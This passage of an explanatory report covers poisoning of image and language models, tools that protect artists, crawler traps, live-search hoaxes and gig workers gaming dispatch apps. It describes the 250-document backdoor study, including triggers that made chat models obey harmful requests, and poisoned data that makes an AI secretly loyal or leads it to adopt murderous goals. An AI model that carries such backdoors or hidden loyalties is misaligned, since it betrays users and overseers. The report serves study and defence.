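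The damage spread to related concepts. Poisoning "dog" also spoiled "puppy" and "husky", so a user couldn't avoid the problem by choosing another word. Poisoning "fantasy art" spoiled requests for paintings by Michael Whelan, a well-known fantasy artist, even when the prompt did not mention fantasy. Distant concepts had error rates no worse than those of a clean model. The spread makes the attack harder for a developer to contain. It also affects people who had no part in the sabotage, such as Whelan's admirers, or Whelan himself if he ever wanted to use the model.

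When the team poisoned 250 concepts in SDXL at once, with 100 pictures each, the whole model began to fail. Its score for how well pictures match their prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24; a model that outputs random noise scores 0.20. Its image quality score, where lower is better, rose from 15.0 to 39.6, compared with 49.4 for noise. Even pictures of "a person" and "a seashell", which the team had not poisoned, were visibly damaged.

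### From 100,000 images to billions

The team trained one of the four models from scratch on a million captioned images. The other three, including SDXL, had already been trained on about 600 million images or more, and the team updated each of them on 100,000 new clean images with the poison mixed in. The "under 100 samples" needed to poison one of these three were competing mainly with the clean images in the update, rather than with the hundreds of millions the model had already seen. If dogs were as common in the update as in LAION-Aesthetic, it contained about 100 clean dog images, and 100 poisoned ones would have equaled them in number.

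The experiment with 250 concepts used 25,000 poisoned pictures. If the other 100,000 pictures in the new data were clean, a fifth of that data was poisoned. Before Nightshade, researchers thought an attacker would need about that share.

For larger training sets the paper gives a rule of thumb. The number of poisoned pictures needed rises in proportion to the number of clean pictures of the concept and its close relatives, and averages about 2% of them. Dragons and related concepts make up 0.104% of LAION-Aesthetic, or some 624,000 images, so poisoning "dragon" in a model trained on the whole collection would take around 12,500 pictures. In a collection of 5 billion with the same proportions it would take over 100,000. These are extrapolations from a model trained on a million images, and nobody has checked whether the rule holds that far. (The backdoors in language models described earlier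 needed roughly the same number of documents whatever the size of the training set, so the two kinds of attack may scale quite differently.)

A hundred thousand altered pictures of dragons would be a lot for one artist to make, but perhaps not for a large community. The artists would have to agree on which concept to target, and preferably on what to turn it into, because Nightshade is strongest when the altered pictures all teach the model the same wrong image. Nightshade's creators suggest that big rights holders could organise this. Disney, for example, might poison its pictures of Cinderella and coordinate with other companies on mermaids. Crawlers would also have to collect the pictures, and AI developers would have to keep them in their training data.

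Small companies look more exposed than large ones because many of them update a public model on a modest set of new pictures, much as the Chicago team did in its tests. A poisoned model also recovers slowly. After feeding 500 poisoned pictures to an older version of Stable Diffusion, the team trained it on another 200,000 clean images, and the attack still succeeded 84% of the time. A developer who notices the problem can go back to an earlier copy of the model, but loses the training done since.

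### Hönig's test and the first-mover problem

The best-known case against these tools is *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI* (2024), by Hönig, Rando and colleagues, including Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich and Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind. The group tested Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, but not Nightshade, against four countermeasures that a forger might use.

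Three of the countermeasures only process the pictures before fine-tuning. One adds a little random noise. Another uses an image model to add noise and then remove it, which also removes much of the cloak. The third, noisy upscaling, adds noise and then applies a model designed to enlarge and clean up noisy pictures. The fourth, which also interferes with the model, is more elaborate but worked no better than the simple ones.

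The researchers used ten artists, five historical and five contemporary, and fine-tuned a model on 18 protected pictures by each. They then generated pictures for ten prompts per artist and showed them to five paid raters alongside imitations made from unprotected work. A method's success rate is the share of the 50 comparisons in which a rater preferred the imitation made from protected pictures. A rate near zero means the protection worked, while 50% means it achieved nothing because raters could not tell the difference.

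Noisy upscaling had a median success rate above 40% against all three tools. The Chicago team had dismissed an earlier attack, IMPRESS, partly because it failed on artists the model did not already know, but noisy upscaling worked about equally well for contemporary artists (43.5%) and historical ones (42.2%). A forger who tried all four methods and kept the best result for each prompt did at least as well as one with unprotected pictures. This comparison slightly favors the attack because it compares the best of four attempts with a single one, but a real forger can also make four attempts.

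Glaze performed poorly even against an ordinary fine-tuning script with no countermeasures. Raters preferred the imitation from protected work over the one from unprotected work about 30% of the time. Hönig and colleagues estimated that the original Glaze results implied a rate of at most 10%. The two groups used slightly different software and settings, and artists can't control which settings a forger picks.

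The raters were crowd workers, because most of the artists the researchers approached did not want to take part in a study exposing the weaknesses of tools they relied on. Artists might well have spotted flaws that the crowd workers missed. But most customers are not artists either, and an artist can still lose a commission to an imitation that fools them. The results also varied a lot between artists, and none of the tools lets an artist check how well it protects her own work.

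Hönig and colleagues think the problem would affect any version of Glaze. Once an artist posts a protected picture, she can't change the protection on copies that other people or internet archives may have saved. A forger can later try several methods on those copies, including ones invented after she posted the picture, and needs only one to work. They add that ineffective protection may be worse than none, because it encourages artists to post pictures they would otherwise have kept back.

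This argument seems right about permanence but is less decisive about whether the tools are worth using. That depends on how many would-be copyists would make any effort to get around them, which the study did not measure. However, the effort required is small, since the best method used standard software that predates Glaze.

### LightShed and sturdier models

Nightshade's makers tested several filters against their own poison and found them weak. One was meant to remove pictures that are unusually hard for a clean model to learn. It discarded 10% of the clean data but let through 159 of 300 poisoned pictures, more than enough for the attack to succeed. Replacing all the captions with machine-written ones barely helped, because the captioning model usually still labeled a poisoned picture of a dog "dog".

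*LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) did much better by training a detector on pairs of clean and poisoned pictures, which anyone who downloads Nightshade can produce in unlimited numbers. In tests, LightShed recognised 99.98% of Nightshade pictures and flagged no clean ones. It then removed the poison. The paper reports that the method also works on Glaze and other tools, and that one detector can learn to recognise several of them.

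*Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (Martin, Chan and Ma, 2025) explains why software can detect the changes that Glaze and Nightshade make to a picture. The changes look like faint random noise but are quite regular and follow the picture's contours. LightShed, a program that removes them, uses a network that learns to ignore the subject and reproduce only the added pattern. If it finds enough of a pattern, it flags the picture as protected and subtracts the pattern. Some artists use both Glaze and Nightshade on the same picture to be safe, but Martin and colleagues found that this makes the changes easier to detect.

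LightShed is a serious problem for Nightshade. If a developer runs a filter that misses two poisoned pictures in 10,000, and Nightshade does not change, artists would have to get half a million poisoned pictures into the developer's collection for 100 to get past it. The LightShed team shares its code only on request and for research, but a large developer could easily build its own version.

Developers can also make the model more resistant to altered images. In *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) retrained Stable Diffusion's feature extractor on pictures with deliberately harmful changes, so that it would give an altered picture nearly the same features as the original. They then fine-tuned a model on 10,000 images, some poisoned. Even a small share of Nightshade pictures corrupted the model when it used the standard extractor,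 but the attack mostly failed with the new one, even when the changes were large enough to see. The new extractor also weakened Glaze and Mist in a test of image editing, which differs somewhat from style mimicry.

This approach needs no detector. Lee and colleagues point out that cleaning every picture in a huge collection takes a lot of computation, while their extractor takes no extra computation to run. However, it has had only a small test, and developers of artists' tools could target the new extractor, although that wouldn't protect pictures already online.

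### Tests in 2026

Removing a cloak no longer takes special software. In *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need...*, Pleimling, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave protected pictures to ordinary image models and asked them to remove the noise. They tried this on six protection schemes, including Mist but not Glaze or Nightshade.

In one test, they trained a model on Mist-protected paintings by Van Gogh and had a classifier judge the style of the pictures it generated. Van Gogh was among the classifier's top three guesses for 1.3% of the pictures. That rose to 74.6% when FLUX, an open image model, cleaned the paintings first, compared with 48.2% for a purpose-built attack. The classifier ranked Van Gogh first only 4% of the time, so the imitation was far from perfect. Another test used cat photographs and had only 15 raters. They judged pictures from a model trained on images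 cleaned by OpenAI's GPT-4o to be better likenesses of cats than pictures from a model trained on images that had never been protected.

LightShed did poorly against Mist in the same study, which counts against its developers' claim that it generalises. This is little comfort to artists, because the general-purpose models succeeded against Mist. Pleimling and colleagues also found that larger and more advanced models remove protections better. FLUX and GPT-4o are no longer the best image models, so the current best can presumably do at least as well.

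*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) deals with a forger who has only the protected picture and doesn't know which tool the artist used. He can still train a cleaning program on ordinary unprotected pictures. Once he has cleaned a picture, he can use it however he likes, because the artist gets only one chance to protect it.

Researchers are still building new protections. Li and colleagues designed StyleGuard to withstand noisy upscaling. It simulates several cleaning models while computing the cloak, and looks for changes that those models will amplify instead of removing. They report that it withstands both noisy upscaling and cleaning models not used in computing the cloak. Pleimling and colleagues tried a similar idea with two other schemes, and it failed both times. In a test on face photographs, only 17% of the pictures kept their protection. They did not test StyleGuard, so it may still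 hold up, but Mist and Glaze were also claimed to be robust against upscaling.

### How the Chicago team replies

The Chicago team says on its website that Glaze is "not a permanent solution" and that a future algorithm could expose pictures that are safe today. It sees Glaze as a stopgap until laws and regulations catch up, and it keeps the code secret to make attacks harder. The team accepts that noisy upscaling had significant results against Glaze 1.1, and it used what it learned to release Glaze 2.1, which resists that attack better. Hönig and colleagues agree that version 2.1 targets their methods, but they say that it does nothing for pictures that artists protected with earlier versions and that attackers can target 2.1 next.

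The Glaze team is less careful elsewhere on the same page, where it assures artists that adding noise to a picture or smoothing it does not break Glaze. Hönig and colleagues found that added noise alone significantly weakened the version they tested. That finding should appear before the reassurance, since artists may rely on the page when deciding whether to post their work.

Shan and colleagues make a different argument for Nightshade, presenting it as a disincentive that can work even if the poison is filtered out. Large companies have promised to respect notices that tell crawlers to stay away, but smaller ones have little reason to. If pictures taken without permission might be poisoned, a developer has to pay for filtering, risk a damaged model, or buy a licence. A filter that removes Nightshade pictures would suit the artists, because it would enforce their "do not train" notices.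 On this view, Nightshade can succeed without damaging any model if it makes unlicensed pictures expensive enough that developers prefer licensed ones.

This is a better argument than the one about ruined models, but it depends on developers discarding the pictures they detect. LightShed cleans those pictures, so developers can use the data that artists meant to withhold. The argument also depends on defences being expensive. Shan and colleagues rightly say that any filter must cope with millions or billions of pictures, but a sturdier feature extractor needs no filter. If Lee and colleagues' result holds at full scale, Nightshade would add almost nothing to the cost of using unlicensed data. Companies too small or careless to use defences would still be at risk, and they may be the ones that ignore the notices.

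### Has anyone damaged a commercial model?

There is no public evidence that Glaze or Nightshade has damaged a commercial image model. All the measured harm comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves, with full control over the training data. The download figures show strong demand for protection among artists but don't measure the tools' effect on developers.

The absence of evidence is not very informative by itself, because a company that found poisoned images in its data would have little reason to announce it, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data of most commercial models. Flawed images could result from poisoning or from a model's ordinary weaknesses. Effects on small fine-tuned models are even harder to track. If Glaze has spoiled a forger's attempt to copy an artist's style, the forger has probably thrown the result away, and the artist will never hear of it.

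Commercial image models have kept improving since Nightshade came out, and severe damage to a major model would be hard to hide. Developers may have filtered out the poisoned images, or their crawlers may have collected too few to matter. The Chicago team told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about Nightshade before publishing the paper, so those companies had more time to prepare than other developers.

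## Website owners who feed false text to language models

Poison Fountain is a web service that produces faulty text and computer code for AI crawlers to collect. Its operators want to spoil the language models trained on it. Unlike artists who use Nightshade to alter their own pictures, website owners who join Poison Fountain pass on material from a stranger.

### Poison Fountain

Futurism reported on the service in January 2026, a week after its launch, and repeated a claim from an anonymous source in The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the service work for major American AI companies. No one has independently confirmed this. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined the project's Reddit forum in *Anti-AI in the Wild* and found that the developer's account had written more than half of the posts. Several people could share that account, but the forum doesn't look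 like a mass movement.

The service's operators ask website owners to hide links to it in their pages, or to set up their servers to send AI crawlers its output instead of the real page. Human visitors are supposed to see the normal site. The service generates new material for every request, and its operators can change that material without asking the website owners. The developer announced 11 new versions between February and June 2026.

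On the project's website, the operators say they agree with Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The anonymous source told The Register that nobody can stop the technology now that it has spread worldwide, so only weapons are left. Unlike most of the artists, people who think this way would not be satisfied by a licence fee. But their argument is flawed, because poisoned pages can only affect models trained in the future and won't stop the ones that have already spread worldwide.

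Zhang and colleagues collected 2,000 of the service's responses in August 2026, and three of the researchers checked a sample of 322. They found defects in 68% of the sample, including broken logic, misuse of real programming functions and invented facts. One sports report mentioned the "Fort Worth Astros", a team that does not exist. They found nothing wrong with the other 32%, so a good deal of the service's text is harmless.

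Little Poison Fountain text seems to have reached training data. The same researchers searched Common Crawl, a public web archive that many AI developers use as a source of text, and found 14 Poison Fountain pages from January to June 2026, all from the address of Poison Fountain's own developer. They also knew of one independent website that served the material, but the archive had no record of it. The true number could be much higher, because AI companies also run their own crawlers and don't publish what they fetch. Still, there is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has damaged any model.

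### Traps, blocks and deleted answers

Other tools mainly waste a crawler's time. Nepenthes, released in January 2025, leads a crawler into an endless maze of generated pages and delivers them slowly. It writes the text with a Markov chain, a simple program that picks each word based on the words that usually follow the previous ones. The text sounds plausible for a few words and then stops making sense. Iocaine builds a similar maze, but its pages contain little beyond titles, links and strings of words.

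Zhang and colleagues sent a crawler through an ordinary test site, and it finished after 395 requests. They also sent it through their own copy of Iocaine, a program that feeds crawlers nonsense text, and stopped it after 1,500 requests, when it still had 5,053 addresses to visit. They class Iocaine as a way to use up a crawler's resources, though the nonsense could also poison a model if a developer trained on it.

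Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for millions of websites, introduced AI Labyrinth in 2025. The tool sends misbehaving crawlers through generated pages, but it is not meant to poison language models. Cloudflare fills the pages with true statements about science because it does not want to spread misinformation. A visitor that follows the hidden links several pages deep is almost certainly a program, so the tool also helps Cloudflare recognise crawlers.

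A trap can also overload its owner's server. *Feeding the crawlers*, a set of 2026 slides posted by the IETF, an internet standards body, describes a website that someone built for a made-up company to attract crawlers. The site served a billion requests in five months, and crawlers that the slides attribute to the Chinese company Alibaba overwhelmed the server. Those crawlers posed as an ordinary Chrome browser arriving from Google. Such disguises make it hard to feed false text only to machines, because an owner who targets only the crawlers that identify themselves will miss the disguised ones, and targeting more visitors may mislead people.

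Most website owners who object to AI crawlers block them. More than a million Cloudflare customers had chosen to do so by July 2025. Even among people who discuss how to resist AI, only a minority are interested in data poisoning. Of the 3,312 Reddit posts in which Zhang and colleagues identified some action against AI, 151 concerned data poisoning, a count that excludes most posts about altered images.

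In May 2024 Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions, announced a deal to supply its content to OpenAI. Some users responded by deleting their answers or replacing them with protest messages. The site restored the answers and suspended some of the accounts.

Researchers at Northwestern University use the term "data strike" for deleting an answer. According to MIT Technology Review's *How to poison the data that Big Tech uses to surveil you* (2021), they distinguish this from data poisoning, which means contributing meaningless or harmful data. A protest message falls somewhere between the two, but it teaches a model nothing false if it openly explains why the answer is gone. Neither tactic could remove the copies that crawlers had already made. Other programmers lost the most while the answers were missing.

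### The 250-document study

The best evidence that a few pages could harm a large model is the experiment with 250 poisoned documents described earlier, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. Researchers from Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute and Alan Turing Institute published it in October 2025. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, scattering 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the training data. In the main runs, each model read about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common ratio for making good use of a training budget. The researchers trained 72 models in total, including repeat runs and extra tests with more or less clean text.

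Each poisoned document started with a piece of ordinary text, followed by a trigger (a fixed string of characters) and then by random tokens. The team wanted a model that would write normally until someone typed the trigger, and then produce gibberish. They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is higher the harder a text is to predict:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) )

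Here N is the number of tokens in the text, and p(wᵢ | w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁) is the probability a language model assigns to each token given the ones before it. The team counted the attack as a success if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the training data was tiny:

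250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035% for the model with 600 million parameters

420,000 ÷ 260 billion = 0.00016% for the model with 13 billion parameters

Researchers in an earlier experiment assumed that the attacker controlled 0.1% of the training data. For the largest model, that share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the same length.

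The team also found that the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data in two other tests. They taught an existing model to switch from English to German at a trigger, and they fine-tuned chat models to obey harmful requests when a trigger appeared.

### Why random errors are harder to teach

This result does not show that random false text harms a model. Nothing else in the training data indicated what should follow the trigger, and all 250 documents trained the models to respond to it in the same way. A Poison Fountain page that misuses a common programming function, however, has to outweigh a huge number of pages that use it correctly. The service's errors also vary from page to page, so they don't reinforce one another as the poisoned documents did.

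The experiment even provides some evidence against the idea. The 250 poisoned documents contained roughly 160,000 random tokens, but the models trained on them still wrote coherent text when the trigger was absent.

False claims about one subject are an intermediate case, because the attacker only has to outweigh what other people have written about that subject. AIhub's *What is AI poisoning?* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced 0.001% of a training set's tokens with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to spread harmful errors. In a training set of 260 billion tokens, that is 2.6 million tokens, about six times as many as the 250 documents contained.

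Nobody has measured how much of Poison Fountain's output it would take to make a model worse at programming in general. If scattered errors had to make up even 1% of 260 billion training tokens, the service would need to get about 1.5 million documents of roughly 1,700 tokens each into the training data, and Common Crawl contained 14 of its documents.

### What happens to a page before training

Developers throw away most of what crawlers collect. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how much false text would survive if someone posted it as comments on other people's websites. They simulated this on archived pages, to avoid harming real sites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. The software that extracts text from web pages kept 71.9% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments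 then passed the filters:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

At that rate, someone would have to try posting on about 190,000 pages to get 250 into the training data. Graf and colleagues think automated posting could do this. Owners who alter their own websites don't need a comment section, but their text still has to get past the filters.

Even when Graf and colleagues left the genuine comments in place, only 7.2% of the pages passed the filters. The low survival rate therefore does not mean that the filters recognise falsehoods.

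Removing duplicates, a routine step in preparing training data, works against traps that repeat the same text. One blogger's home-made maze served the same pages under many addresses, so the 179 copies in Common Crawl contained only 55 distinct documents. Removing duplicates does little against Poison Fountain, whose 14 archived pages were all different.

Quality filters check text for features including language, length, repetition and style. Whether they stop a maze depends largely on how its pages are formatted. The three public filtering systems that Zhang and colleagues tested kept at most 6.7% of the text from Nepenthes and Iocaine, but two of them kept 69.1% and 63.6% of the pages from the blogger's maze. The researchers also searched part of FineWeb, a public training set built from Common Crawl, and found a single Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents.

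Errors in well-formed text can also get past such filters. One filter kept 0.1% of Poison Fountain's prose and another kept 50.8%, but the errors did not account for either result. A code filter passed 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of genuine code. That test assumes someone has uploaded the faulty code to a public code collection, because the filter takes its material from those collections. Code on an ordinary web page would be collected by a different route.

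AI developers can also exclude text by its source, without judging whether it is true. The Poison Fountain pages in Common Crawl all came from an address that the project's developer had advertised, so anyone who read the forum could have blocked them. Websites that quietly pass on the same material would be harder to find.

Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims.

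Testing the finished model makes it hard for saboteurs to harm ordinary users without alerting the developer. A hidden trigger can survive ordinary tests because the testers don't know what to type, but it also doesn't affect ordinary users. General damage would affect them, but it would also lower the model's test scores. Developers can check code more easily than prose because they can run it. Using a language model to find defects is less reliable. Six models that Zhang and colleagues tried often disagreed with the human checkers about which documents were defective.

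Later training can weaken the effect of poisoned data. Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean data. The smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept about 40% of the bias, while one with 709 million kept less than 15%. In the 250-document study, further clean training slowly weakened the language-switching trigger, but the study did not test whether its triggers would survive the fine-tuning that a commercial model receives.

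Fine-tuning can also introduce problems that no filter would catch. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a study in which researchers trained a model on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. None of the training examples was malicious, but when the researchers told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film. Website owners rarely supply fine-tuning data, so this technique would be more useful to an insider than to a protester.

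### False pages found by live search

Many chatbots search the web before they answer, so a false page can mislead them without entering their training data. *Poisoning AI Training Data* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing an article about the best technology reporters at eating hot dogs. The journalist claimed first place, citing a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Less than 24 hours later, ChatGPT and Google's AI products were repeating the claim, though Anthropic's Claude was not fooled.

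The chatbots found the article by searching. Despite the title of Schneier's post, their training data was almost certainly not poisoned, because the article was a day old and training a large model takes weeks or months. They presumably repeated its claims because nobody else had written about the subject. Some answers noted that the article might be a joke. After the journalist added a line saying that it was not satire, the chatbots seemed to treat it more seriously for a while.

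Opponents of AI have used the same weakness. In June 2026 the search engine DuckDuckGo displayed an AI-written claim that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. Dellinger (2026), in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traced the claim partly to a Reddit group that makes up stories for AI models to repeat, including a popular one that Vance had rabies. The AI seems to have added some of the confusion. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), which covered the same hoax, reported that a Reddit group of this kind had gained 46,000 followers since January.

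A false page found through live search affects a chatbot's answers quickly, and its author can check the result by asking the chatbot. The effect is also much easier to undo. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) notes that a chatbot's operator can block a website from its searches, whereas removing false material from a trained model may require expensive retraining. For activists who want publicity, the rabies story achieved more in a day than Poison Fountain is known to have achieved in most of a year. But the search engine it embarrassed had been attracting people who wanted to avoid AI.

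### Harm to users and bystanders

If Poison Fountain ever works as intended, AI users will be the first to suffer. One of its code samples reverses a check, so the program saves an empty value whenever there is data to save. The code is valid and looks normal. If a coding assistant learned to write code like this, a programmer might accept its suggestion without noticing the mistake. In billing or hospital software, the mistake could hurt people who had never used AI.

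Glaze can hurt mostly people who copy an artist without permission, whereas Poison Fountain's errors could hurt anyone, and its operators choose errors that are hard to notice. The service probably does little harm at present because it probably has little effect, but it would become harder to justify as it became more effective.

Its supporters could reply that unreliable models will drive people away from AI, which would prevent greater harm later. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes both this hope and the risk of collateral damage. But people would have to notice the errors first, and some would notice only after acting on a wrong answer, which is a serious objection, as the medical experiment shows.

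DFRLab expects smaller companies and the makers of open models to be the most exposed to false text, because they rely more on public archives and filter them less carefully. The largest companies, which the activists presumably most want to hurt, can best afford to check their data.

Traps and blocks also affect people who use crawlers for purposes other than collecting training data. Tori Noble, writing in Techdirt in June 2026, points out that journalists and researchers use crawlers to investigate discrimination and find security flaws, and that the Internet Archive uses them to preserve old web pages. She also accepts that AI crawlers can slow websites down or knock them offline. Owners of affected sites have a good reason to block or slow the crawlers, but that doesn't mean they need to give them false information.

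### Fraudsters and states

Governments are already trying to influence what chatbots say, and they have far more money than the activists. Gault (2026) reports in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* that an Israeli-funded think tank publishes AI-written essays for chatbots to find. Novak (2026), in *Israel Seeds Internet With Articles From Opaque Group to Influence AI Chatbots*, cites Politico's figures that Israel has spent at least $100 million since 2023 on influencing American opinion. Israel spends some of its money on material meant for chatbots.

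Russian propaganda has also reached public training sources. DFRLab found that by November 2025 Common Crawl contained about 40,000 English-language pages from Pravda, a network of pro-Kremlin websites, up from 37 a year earlier. The lab could not test whether models had learned from these pages, because the training data for the model it used, Meta's Llama 3.1, ended in 2023. The lab did get Llama 3.1 to reproduce, almost word for word, an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times.

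Getting false text into an archive does not guarantee success, even for a state. Common Crawl stored nearly 10,000 pages from a website belonging to Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them.

None of these campaigns needed the activists' tools. States want people to believe a particular story and fraudsters want them to buy a particular product, so random errors in computer code are of little use to either. The rabies hoax was closer to what they need because it got a chatbot to repeat a chosen falsehood, but states and advertisers had worked out how to do that on their own.

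The more specific danger is that someone could take over Poison Fountain or imitate it. Participating websites have agreed to publish whatever its unidentified operators send them. If the operators had other motives, or if someone broke into the service, those websites could start supplying propaganda or many copies of the same security flaw. The 250 documents were effective because of that kind of repetition. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) discusses an extreme version, in which an attacker uses poisoned data to make an advanced AI system secretly loyal to someone who wants to seize power. Nothing suggests that Poison Fountain's operators have such plans, but the website owners have no way to check.

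## Drivers and couriers who game the software that manages them

Algorithmic management is the use of software to assign, price, rate and discipline work. The best-known examples are platforms such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash, whose drivers and couriers are usually independent contractors and deal with an app instead of a supervisor. Many of them have learned to trick the app. A driver who tricks a dispatch system can tell within minutes whether it worked by whether he gets a better fare, while a website owner who feeds false text to a crawler may never find out what happened to it.

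### Working for an app

The app sends a driver an offer, which he has a short time to accept or decline. The software selects which drivers see each offer, partly by who is nearby, and sets the price, which rises when customers outnumber drivers (Uber calls this surge pricing). Customers rate the driver afterwards, and the company can suspend or close his account, which drivers call deactivation.

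*Algorithms at Work*, a 2020 review by the management scholars Katherine Kellogg, Melissa Valentine and Angèle Christin, describes how employers use software to control workers. Employers direct workers by restricting what they see and recommending what to do next, evaluate them by recording and rating their work, and discipline them by rewarding some and replacing others. Human bosses also do these things, but drivers can argue with them.

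According to the Pulitzer Center's *The Gig Workers Fighting Back Against the Algorithms* (2022), Gojek, Indonesia's largest ride-hailing company, can freeze a driver's account for delivering a parcel to the wrong door. The software also marks drivers down for being inactive, even if they are ill with covid. Drivers in Jakarta call an account *gacor* if it gets a steady stream of orders that no one can explain.

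Workers often don't know what a job will pay. In Fortune (2023), a DoorDash courier who had won a seat in Colorado's legislature complained that the app hides part of some tips. Base pay was $2.50 for a short trip and $3.25 or $3.50 for a longer one, so couriers accepted poor offers hoping for a hidden tip. The app also bundled decent offers with untipped ones. Mission Local (2022) spent a day with Rondu Gantt, a San Francisco courier who began with a strategy for choosing orders but soon dropped it and chased whatever came up.

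### Switching off together at Reagan National

In May 2019 the local television station WJLA reported that drivers at Reagan National Airport, near Washington, were raising their own fares. According to its report, *Uber, Lyft Drivers Manipulate Fares at Reagan National Causing Artificial Price Surges*, 120 to 150 drivers would wait in the airport's rideshare lot for the evening rush. One driver quoted in Youn (2019), *Uber, Lyft drivers coordinate to manipulate surge pricing at Virginia airport*, explained that they all turned off their apps at once about five minutes before a flight landed. With no drivers available, the software raised the price, and a minute or two later the drivers turned their apps back on to get the higher fare. They did this several times a night.

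By turning off their apps, the drivers lowered the number of available drivers that the software counted. The count was accurate in a narrow sense, since a driver with his app off is unavailable, but the software responded to a staged shortage as if it were real. Drivers earned more because passengers paid higher fares. The drivers had complained that the companies kept 35% to 40% of the fare, but if the companies took their usual cut of the surge price, they also profited from the trick.

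Lyft threatened to deactivate drivers who tampered with prices. Uber said the practice was not widespread and that it had systems to prevent it. But WJLA then found drivers doing the same in other cities, according to Complex's *Uber and Lyft Drivers Are Reportedly Tricking the App*. Mass log-offs were already an old trick by then. *Decline Now*, by Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), collects 30 cases of people acting together to influence or understand an algorithm, and its sources for the mass log-off go back to 2014.

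### DoorDash and the $7 floor

Dave Levy and Nikos Kanelopoulos, two DoorDash couriers, started the #DeclineNow campaign in 2019. They had noticed that when one courier declined an order, the app seemed to offer it to another for more, typically an extra 25 cents, so they urged couriers to decline every order below $7. By April 2021 their online forum had 40,000 members, according to Bloomberg's *DoorDash drivers game algorithm to increase pay* (2021).

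The offers couriers were declining could lose them money. Sigg and colleagues cite a survey by Working Washington, a labour group, in which the pay for nearly a third of DoorDash orders did not cover basic expenses.

#DeclineNow is barely sabotage. A courier who won't deliver a meal for $3 presses a button that DoorDash itself provides, and the app learns something true about what he will accept. This is much like a strike, except that it applies to one order at a time and the courier stays logged in, using the pricing software to make the company pay more. The next courier gains. The one who declined gets nothing from that order, and the customer may get a cold dinner.

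DoorDash replied that couriers are independent contractors and need not accept any delivery, according to Jalopnik's *DoorDash Drivers Game The App To Get Paid More*. Saying otherwise would likely have made them sound like employees. But DoorDash also gave "Top Dasher" status to couriers who accepted most of their offers, which in effect rewarded them for not joining others in declining deliveries.

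The evidence that the campaign worked is thin. Sigg and colleagues cite an experiment that members of a Facebook group ran on themselves, in which couriers who accepted every offer grossed $12.41 an hour and those who declined low offers grossed $21.15. The difference doesn't show that declining made the app raise its offers. A courier who takes only the good orders will earn more even if the app never raises an offer, as long as there are enough good orders to keep him busy. The better evidence concerns single orders. In 2023 James Farrar, a British campaigner for gig workers, reported that the delivery company Deliveroo had raised an offer from £6.04 to £9.20 over 90 minutes as he kept refusing it.

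Members of #DeclineNow said they had raised pay in Pennsylvania's Lehigh Valley, where Levy worked. That is plausible because, as Trans.INFO's *DoorDash drivers betting on solidarity to beat algorithm and increase pay* points out, the market there was small enough for a few refusals to matter. Bloomberg found no reliable way to measure the campaign's overall effect.

### Phones in trees

In the summer of 2020, smartphones began to appear in trees near Amazon delivery stations and Whole Foods shops in the Chicago suburbs. They were part of a scheme to get work from Amazon Flex, an app through which people deliver parcels and groceries in their own cars. Fortune (2020) put the pay at $18 an hour for routes of two to four hours. Some jobs were "Instant Offers", which drivers had only a few minutes to accept, and the app favoured whoever was closest. Bloomberg's *Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones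 in Trees to Get More Work* (2020) explained that drivers in on the scheme synced their own phones with the ones in the tree and waited nearby, while Amazon's software treated the location of the phone in the tree as the driver's.

Drivers who used phones hung in trees got jobs that would otherwise have gone to other drivers. Drivers who knew about the scheme suspected that an intermediary was charging people for access, against Amazon's rules, according to *Read Amazon Drivers Are Hanging Smartphones in Trees to Get More Work* (2020), a blogger's notes on the Bloomberg story. Amazon probably lost very little, since the groceries were still delivered.

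Amazon closed the loophole within days. In Bloomberg's follow-up, *Amazon Drivers Say Smartphones-In-Trees Scheme Has Been Thwarted*, drivers in several cities said the way Amazon assigned routes had suddenly changed. Drivers farther from the depots began to get more offers, while those who had used the trick got fewer.

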